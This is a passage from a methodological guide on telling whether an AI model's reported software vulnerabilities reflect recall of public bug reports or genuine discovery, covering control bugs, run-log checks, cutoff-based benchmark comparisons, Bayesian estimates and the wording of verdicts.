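Several of these tests need a bug that the model can't have read about. A bug that a researcher found by hand and kept private is an ideal control. Sean Heelan used his own findings this way when he tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network.

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes two set-ups. The control was CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free, in which the program keeps using memory after releasing it. In the first set-up, he gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, chosen to include everything needed to understand the control bug. In the second, he gave it about 12,000 lines covering all the commands a client can send. The prompt asked for use-after-free bugs and explained what ksmbd does. The model had no tools, so it couldn't look anything up.

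| Set-up | Model | Runs | Runs that found the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,300 lines | o3 | 100 | 8 |
| About 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 3 |
| About 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 | 0 |
| About 12,000 lines | o3 | 100 | 1 |

In the smaller set-up, o3 reported no bug in 66 runs and produced 28 false positives. These counts and the 8 successes add up to 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report. In the larger set-up, Heelan noticed a report of a second use-after-free that he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. It became CVE-2025-37899. He doesn't say how many runs reported the new bug, but he estimates about 50 false reports for each real one.

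The control gives a rough estimate of how often o3 finds a bug of this kind without having read about it. Its 8 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. If o3 had found a disputed bug of similar difficulty in 80 of 100 runs, it would be reasonable to suspect recall. The drop from 8 successes to 1 also shows why the evaluator has to give the model the same amount of code for both bugs.

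The control is useful only if the bug was secret when the model was trained. Heelan found the bug himself, but he doesn't say when a report or fix first became public. An evaluator who copies his method should record that date and check that it falls after the model's training cutoff.

In some of its reports on the control, o3 identified a problem that Heelan's write-up had missed, so it can't have copied the point from there. This also suggests that o3 was analysing the code. Heelan had proposed repairing the control by clearing the pointer to the released memory. That isn't enough, because two connections can share one session and the second might use the memory just before the first clears the pointer. Heelan realised this only when he read the new report, and then found that o3 had already recognised the problem in some of the earlier ones. However, he had used the same property of shared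 sessions in an earlier ksmbd bug, so o3 might have read about it in that context.

The second bug is not fully independent of the control. A commenter on Heelan's post pointed out that the two are closely related, since both involve releasing the same user record. Heelan also narrowed the search by telling o3 which class of bug to look for, though he couldn't have deliberately pointed it to the second bug because he didn't know about it.

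### Reading the run log for recall

The log of the original search is the only record of what the model did in that run. Evaluators checking the log for recall have to look for different signs than when they check whether the repository supplied the answer.

The clearest sign of recall is a detail that the model couldn't have got from its prompt or from any file it had opened. *RustMizan* reports a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro named a CVE and cited specific line numbers from memory, although the prompt contained no advisory. An automated search of a small part of the logs found this run, even though the renaming test had shown no contamination in the average scores. The researchers had asked each model for its "thought process, recall, and explanation", which may have led Gemini to mention what it remembered. Other evaluators could add that wording to their prompts without extra work.

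In a FreeBSD log, such details would include CVE-2007-3999, the name `svcauth_gss_validate()`, or a mention of MIT's fix before the model opened MIT's file. The evaluator should check each detail against the real record, because models also invent CVE numbers. A wrong number with an accurate description may still indicate recall.

Searching logs for statements that the model has seen the material before is less useful. *Sifting the Noise* searched 15,636 logs for phrases such as "training data", "memorized" and "I've seen this before", and found no statement that the model had seen the benchmark. A search limited to those phrases would also miss logs in which the model only named the CVE.

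An immediate answer is another possible sign of recall. *CyberEvolver* (2026) audited successful runs of hacking exercises in which agents have to retrieve a secret string. It looked for agents that submitted the string before doing any real work on the target, or whose answer wasn't supported by anything they had observed. The runs generally showed many steps of inspection, testing and revision. An immediate answer is good evidence of recall when the secret is arbitrary, because nobody can deduce it without doing the work. It is weaker evidence for a vulnerability, because an experienced reader may spot an unchecked copy at once. Speed is more suspicious if the bug depends on several files and the model names it after opening only one.

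If the log shows the model proposing several explanations, testing them and dropping the ones that fail, that is evidence of analysis, because a model that knew the answer would have little reason to pursue the others. But a vague memory can also start a search that requires real analysis. The model might remember that this kind of code once had a length problem, check three wrong places and find the bug in the fourth. The evaluator should therefore look at what first made the model suspect that code, as well as how it confirmed the bug.

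All of this assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which may not be true. *RustMizan* gives this warning about its own logs, citing *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond True or False* (2026) adds evidence from vulnerability reports that models' reasoning was frequently flawed even when they correctly decided whether code was vulnerable. If the stated argument is wrong but the conclusion is right, the conclusion may have come from recall, a familiar pattern or luck. In Fort's patched-copy runs, the conclusion was also wrong, and models supported it with false arguments about negative lengths.

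If a log contains a correct CVE number that appears nowhere in the model's files, that is strong evidence that the model remembered the old bug, though it may have done so only after finding the new one. But the model may have used an earlier bug even if the log doesn't mention one.

Checking more logs can help somewhat. If a model relying on an old advisory mentions it in one run out of five, the advisory will be missing from a single log 80% of the time, but from all of 20 independent logs only about 1% of the time. More logs don't help if the model never mentions such sources, so the evaluator also needs the altered-code tests, which depend on the model's answers rather than its account of how it reached them.

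## Combining the evidence into a verdict

A test on one bug rarely settles whether the model recalled it, even when repeated many times. Comparing results across hundreds of bugs can show more, because a model that relies on recall should do better on bugs published before its training cutoff than on later ones. The evaluator can use the size of that difference as a starting estimate of how likely it is that the model recalled a particular bug, then adjust the estimate using the checks on that bug.

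### Success before and after the cutoff

Three recent benchmarks have made this comparison with different tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 bugs from 188 projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had tested. An agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the bug, and must build a proof of concept that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The bugs became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so the team could split them at each model's cutoff.

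In the newer benchmark *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), agents get the code but no description, and must find a bug, trigger it and repair it themselves. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the fixes for 100 Linux kernel bugs and asked it to build a proof of concept for each.

| Source | Task | Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
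|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reproduce a described bug | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| | | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| | | o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |
| Shi and colleagues | Find, trigger and repair a bug | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 per task | 19.4% | 18.8% |
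| | | Claude Opus 4.5, no spending limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| | | GPT-5.2, $10 per task | 21.7% | 13.0% |
| Pu and colleagues | Reproduce a bug from its fix | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) |
| | | GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect. But a gap can fail to reach significance because the sample is small. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 4.1 percentage points after its cutoff. If exposure caused the whole drop, it accounted for about 42% of the model's earlier successes. A 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated with a method suited to small counts, runs from about −1 to 7 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better after its cutoff, but its interval of about −9 to 5 points also allows for a sizeable effect.

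Wang and colleagues add that the models' low success rates are a sign that the tasks require reasoning. These rates do limit how much the models could have recalled. GPT-4.1 failed on about 90% of the bugs that were public before its cutoff, so exposure was usually not enough for it to succeed. But the rates don't show how it solved the other 10%.

GPT-4.1 also tried the tasks without descriptions, which is closer to discovery. It reproduced 3.5% of the bugs overall and the same share of those published after its cutoff (5 of 142). Those five successes are good evidence that a model can find a bug without having read a report of it, although text about related bugs could still have helped. They are too few for a precise comparison, since they are compatible with a true rate for bugs published after the cutoff of anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%.

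### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model finds 40 of 100 bugs published before its cutoff and 30 of 100 published afterwards. If the two groups are equally difficult, the model would have found about 30 of the earlier bugs without any exposure. The other 10 successes, a quarter of the 40, would then come from exposure. The 95% interval for the gap is

0.40 − 0.30 ± 1.96 · √(0.40 · 0.60 / 100 + 0.30 · 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.13,

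or about −3 to 23 points. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, and also with exposure accounting for more than half of the earlier successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap, the evaluator would need about 350 bugs in each group. Post-cutoff bugs are usually the scarce ones, and adding more old bugs helps very little once the newer group is the smaller one.

*SEC-bench* (2025) shows the limits of a small sample. It compared 15 bugs from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. On the repair task, GPT-4o did 6.7 percentage points better on the newer bugs and Claude 3 Haiku did 6.7 points worse, a difference of one bug in each case.

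The older and newer groups of bugs also have to be equally difficult. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 29.2% of race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of two operations, and 64.5% of other bugs. If race conditions made up 10% of the older group and 38% of the newer group, the model would, at those rates, reproduce 61% of the older group and 51% of the newer one. An evaluator could easily mistake that 10-point gap, which comes only from the mix of bugs, for recall.

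Race conditions made up 24.1% of the older group of bugs and 23.8% of the newer one, and the mix of memory errors was similar too. This makes the comparison fairer, but with only 100 bugs the interval for the 6-point gap still runs from about −13 to 26 points. The results also changed when the team repeated the whole experiment. The agent failed to reproduce 11 bugs that it had reproduced the first time, and reproduced 7 that it had not.

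### Why recall may leave no gap

Comparing dates can work when the effect is strong. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tested this method on 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with known contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a break in performance at their own cutoff, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.017, and neither showed one at the other cutoffs tested. If newer problems were harder, one would expect both models to get worse at the same date, so a break at each model's own cutoff is better evidence of exposure than a before-and-after gap alone.

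Evaluators could test two models with different training cutoffs on the same vulnerabilities. If the newer model's advantage is largest on bugs published between the two cutoffs, and smaller on bugs published after both, exposure during training is a likely reason.

But rewriting the questions can remove the gap. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,643 questions that a language model had written from mathematics and physics papers. Accuracy was on average about 2 points higher after the cutoff. On fill-in-the-blank questions made directly from abstracts of such papers, performance mostly fell after the cutoff. In one set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 45.1% to 41.5%. Rewriting the LiveCodeBench problems with a language model also removed most or all of the gap there.

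This may matter for CyberGym, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rephrase the developers' commit messages into the descriptions that agents received. A model might recognise the original message but not the new wording. However, the agents also received the original code, which could trigger a memory by itself, and Zhang and colleagues did not test security tasks. The rewritten descriptions are therefore only a possible reason for the small gaps.

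The choice of task can also hide recall. Pu and colleagues' agent already had the fix, so remembering it would have added little. Only remembering an exploit or technical write-up could have made the agent do much better on the older bugs than on newer ones.

The CyberGym-E2E rates in the table count a task as a success if the agent found and repaired any bug, even if it wasn't the original bug, whose disclosure date put the task in the older or newer group. In the main test, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of tasks by this measure, but its repair also stopped the crash from the original bug on only 7.6% of tasks. Many successes may therefore have involved other bugs with other dates, which would blur any difference between the groups. Comparing the groups only on successes with the original bugs would be a better test, though it would leave fewer cases.

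### Moving known bugs into other code

Researchers can test the same bugs in original and altered code instead of comparing old bugs with new ones. Shen and colleagues made such altered versions for *PatchBench* but did not directly compare the two versions of each bug. They also selected bugs whose fix belongs outside the functions listed in the crash report, which could make the bugs harder to fix.

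Testing the agent on the same bugs in both the original and altered code would require fewer bugs. Suppose it finds 40 of 100 bugs in the original code and 30 in the altered code, with 15 found only in the original and 5 only in the altered version. The gap is again 10 points, but its interval, about 1 to 19 points, no longer includes zero because each bug serves as its own control. As in the renaming test, the evaluator should compare this drop with the drop for post-cutoff bugs.

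Shen and colleagues' measure of patch similarity also needs such a control. They compare an agent's patch with the developers' patch on a scale from 0 to 1. The changed lines contribute 60% of the score, and the control flow and data flow around them 40%. They treat a score above 0.75 as memorisation. On SEC-bench, 22.0% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 0.75, and so did 27.7% of those from Claude Code with Opus 4.8. If 20% of patches for bugs published after the cutoff also scored above 0.75, most of these high scores would not be evidence of memorisation.

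Another control is a set of bugs written specially for the test. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated bug-finding systems, used 63 such bugs. If the organisers kept them private, no report or fix for them can have been in the training data. Shen and colleagues point out that writing them by hand is expensive, and artificial bugs may differ from the ones programmers introduce by accident.

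### Estimating the chance of recall for one bug

Group results describe an average, whereas the evaluator usually has to judge a particular bug. Bayes' rule shows how to update the starting estimate with new evidence:

odds of recall after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model recalled the bug ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes recall more likely, and one below 1 less likely. All figures in the following example are assumptions.

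Suppose the evaluator initially puts the chance of recall at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and then searches for a near-identical public bug. Suppose also that such a search finds a match for 81% of findings that a model recalled and about 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio for recall is then about 8 if the search finds a match and 19% ÷ 90%, or about 0.21, if it doesn't.

If the program contains widely copied code, near-identical bugs may be public for 40% of the bugs a model finds without recall, so a match has a ratio of only 2. Finally, if a model passes the patched-copy test 45% of the time when it recalled the bug and 90% of the time when it did not, a pass has a ratio of 0.5.

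| Evidence | Assumed ratio | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | None | 30% |
| A near-identical bug is public | 8 | 77% |
| A near-identical bug is public, in much-copied code | 2 | 46% |
| A good search finds no match | 0.21 | 8% |
| No match, and the model passes the patched-copy test | 0.21 × 0.5 | 4% |

The two estimates for a public match fall on opposite sides of 50%, even though the evaluator found the same thing in both cases. For a bug like the one in FreeBSD, where the public match is certain, the verdict depends heavily on how often such matches occur without recall, which nobody has measured.

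The starting estimate is uncertain too. In the earlier example, exposure accounted for a quarter of the model's successes on older bugs, but the interval ran from none to more than half. Benchmark bugs with known reports may also be a poor guide to a bug with no known report. If the evaluator starts at 60% instead of 30%, the chance of recall after the two reassuring checks in the last row is 14% instead of 4%.

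### The limits of the calculation

An evaluator can measure the chance that a model passes a test *without* recall by using bugs published after the model's training cutoff. The chance that it passes *with* recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of real findings that a model is known to have recalled.

In principle, the evaluator can work it out from the group results. Suppose a model passes the patched-copy test for 90% of its post-cutoff findings and for 32 of its 40 pre-cutoff findings, or 80%. If a quarter of the 40 came from recall, the pass rate with recall, *x*, must satisfy

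0.25*x* + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.80,

so *x* is 50%, and the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.56. But with only 40 findings, the measured 80% could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, and *x* could then be almost anything from 0 to 100%. That is before counting the uncertainty about the quarter.

Fine-tuned models like those in *RustMizan* provide clear examples of recall, but their recall is unusually strong, so a ratio measured on them would look more reassuring than it should.

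The checks can also miss recall for the same reason. Suppose the source is an obscure mailing-list message. The evaluator's search is likely to miss it, and the model may remember it too vaguely to fail the patched-copy test. Both reassuring results would then be due to the message's obscurity, and multiplying the two ratios would count it twice. If the patched-copy test adds no evidence once the search has found nothing, the chance of recall stays at 8% instead of falling to 4%.

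This mistake is especially tempting when a test is repeated. If a model passes the patched-copy test 20 times, multiplying the odds by 0.5 for each pass would wrongly reduce them by a factor of about a million. The 20 runs show how reliably the model passes, but they still count as one test with one ratio, because a model that can recall a bug and also read a length check may pass every time.

It is better to combine checks that can fail for different reasons. *Sifting the Noise*, for example, combines a test on file names, a search of run logs and a test on newer code. An evaluator who uses Bayes' rule should publish the assumed ratios and a range of answers, because a single figure such as 4% looks like a measurement even though it depends on those assumptions.

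### Wording the verdict

The wording of a verdict should depend on what the evaluator found, not on an estimated probability. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in mobile apps, is a useful example. It judges whether an agent triggered a vulnerability separately from whether the discovery was new. To judge whether it was new, the benchmark considers the model's training cutoff, which version of the app the agent searched and what the agent could look up during the run. For GLM-5.2, whose developer had published no cutoff, it used the date of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol triggered one vulnerability that had been public for more than two years before the model's cutoff. The agent still gets credit for triggering the bug, but the evaluator can't claim that the model discovered something new.

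By contrast, *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes its bug-finding system as able to identify "previously unknown vulnerabilities". The system's language models proposed 190 vulnerabilities in eight projects, and automatic tests reproduced 144 of them. This is fairly good evidence that many of the bugs are real, but none of the system's six stages searches for earlier reports.

The table gives a wording for each result. The evaluator should use the first row that applies. A silent fix is also a prior record, but it has its own row because the claim and the evidence are different.

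| What the checks found | Claim that may be made | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior record found**, such as an advisory, issue or message | "The model rediscovered a bug that had been public since [date]." | The earliest record, its date, the training cutoff and the run log |
| **Silent fix found** | "The model found a bug that upstream had fixed on [date] without a security notice. The version it searched was still vulnerable." | The fix, the versions before and after it, the results of the proof of concept on both, and the run log |
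| **Same defect public in a clone** | "We found no earlier report of this bug in [program]. The same defect had been public in [other program] since [date]." | Both functions side by side, evidence that they share an origin, the older report and the results of the recall tests |
| **Only similar bugs public** | "We found no earlier record of this bug. The closest public bug is [name], which has the same [task or type of mistake]." | The closest bug, an explanation of what it gives away, the searches and the results of the recall tests |
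| **No prior record found** | "We found no public record of this bug or a close relative from before [date of finding]." | The searches and their dates, the maintainers' answers, the proof of concept and the results of the recall tests |

None of these sentences means that the bug was unknown to the model. The evaluator needs to add a second sentence about the recall tests, such as "In 20 runs on altered code, the model found the bug as often as in the original" or "We did not test for recall." If the evaluator found signs of recall, the second sentence should describe them, even if the evaluator found no public record of the bug.

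If a record dates from after the training cutoff, the first sentence should state that too. The evaluator can then write that the bug was public when the model found it, that the earliest known record is later than the training data, and that the run log shows no access to it. All three facts matter because a reader told only that the bug was "already known" may wrongly conclude that the model remembered it.

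The evaluator may write "The maintainers did not know of this bug" only if the maintainers have confirmed it, and should give the date their answer applies to. Without an answer, the evaluator can make claims only about the public record.

For every row, the evaluator should also publish the conditions recorded before the search and the number of runs, including failed ones. It is also useful to list the steps taken to clean the source code, an item in the minimal checklist that Le and colleagues propose for vulnerability repair benchmarks.

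The evaluator may have to withhold some of the supporting documents until users have installed the fix, but can publish the verdict with a hash of the documents in the meantime. The verdict should include the date of the last search, because a private report or an old commit may surface later. If one does, the evaluator should move the finding to another row and leave the earlier wording visible.

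### Judging a batch from a random sample

Nobody can run all these checks on thousands of findings, but a random sample can show how many of them probably had a prior record. The evaluator should work in this order:

1. Merge duplicate findings and remove reports that aren't real bugs. If there are too many to check, leave them in and count the false ones in the sample.
2. Fix the list and publish its hash.
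3. Choose the sample with random numbers that nobody could have known when the list was fixed, such as the result of a later public lottery.
4. Run the same checks on every bug in the sample, and report the ones that remain undecided.

Suppose a company has 10,000 real bugs and the evaluator checks 200. If 30 of them have a prior record, the estimate for the whole batch is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%, or 1,000 to 2,000 bugs. If none of the 200 has a prior record, the share in the batch is probably below 1.5%, but that could still be 150 bugs. Precision depends mainly on sample size, so a sample of 200 would be nearly as informative about a batch of 100,000.

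The search will miss some records. If it finds only 81% of them, as in the Bayesian example, finding records for 15% of the sample suggests a true share of about 18.5%. The evaluator can estimate the miss rate by hiding some bugs with known records among the 200 and counting how many the searchers identify. If most bugs in the sample come from a few large projects, the estimate is also less reliable than the sample size suggests, because those projects may have unusually good or bad records. The evaluator can reduce this problem by taking a separate random sample from each group of projects and weighting the results by the number of bugs in each group.

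The findings that companies have had reviewed so far are not such a sample. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202, or 27%, as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the total number of reviewed findings at 1,900. If the two counts cover the same reviews, about 92% of the reviewed findings came from the 27% that the model rated most severe.

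Anthropic's November dashboard has the same gap, because outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates. Without assumptions about the unreviewed candidates, the share of real bugs among all candidates could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the 94.2% rate among reviewed candidates can't be applied to the rest.

Agreement about a bug's severity doesn't show whether anybody had already reported it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that contractors checked 198 findings and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Even if those findings were a perfect sample, this would show only that the model judges severity well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised the company for extrapolating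 from those 198 to thousands, but 198 would be enough if the findings were a random sample, since the 89% would then be accurate to within about 4 points. The more important question is how Anthropic chose them.

Showcased bugs are even further from a random sample. A company naturally presents the oldest, most dangerous or most surprising findings, and it can describe in detail only those it can safely disclose. Suppose a model had recalled half of 10,000 findings. The company could still pick ten impressive examples from the other 5,000, and their lack of any sign of recall would reveal nothing about the half that the model recalled. Recall may also be more common among showcased bugs than in the whole batch, because famous old programs make good stories and have more written about them.

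Benchmarks built from published AI discoveries have the same selection bias. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether a scanner can rediscover a fixed set of AI-discovered CVEs, which it distinguishes from a census of what AI systems find. A high score would show that a scanner can find those bugs, but not how many of the original discoveries were new or how the scanner would do on the thousands of unpublished findings.
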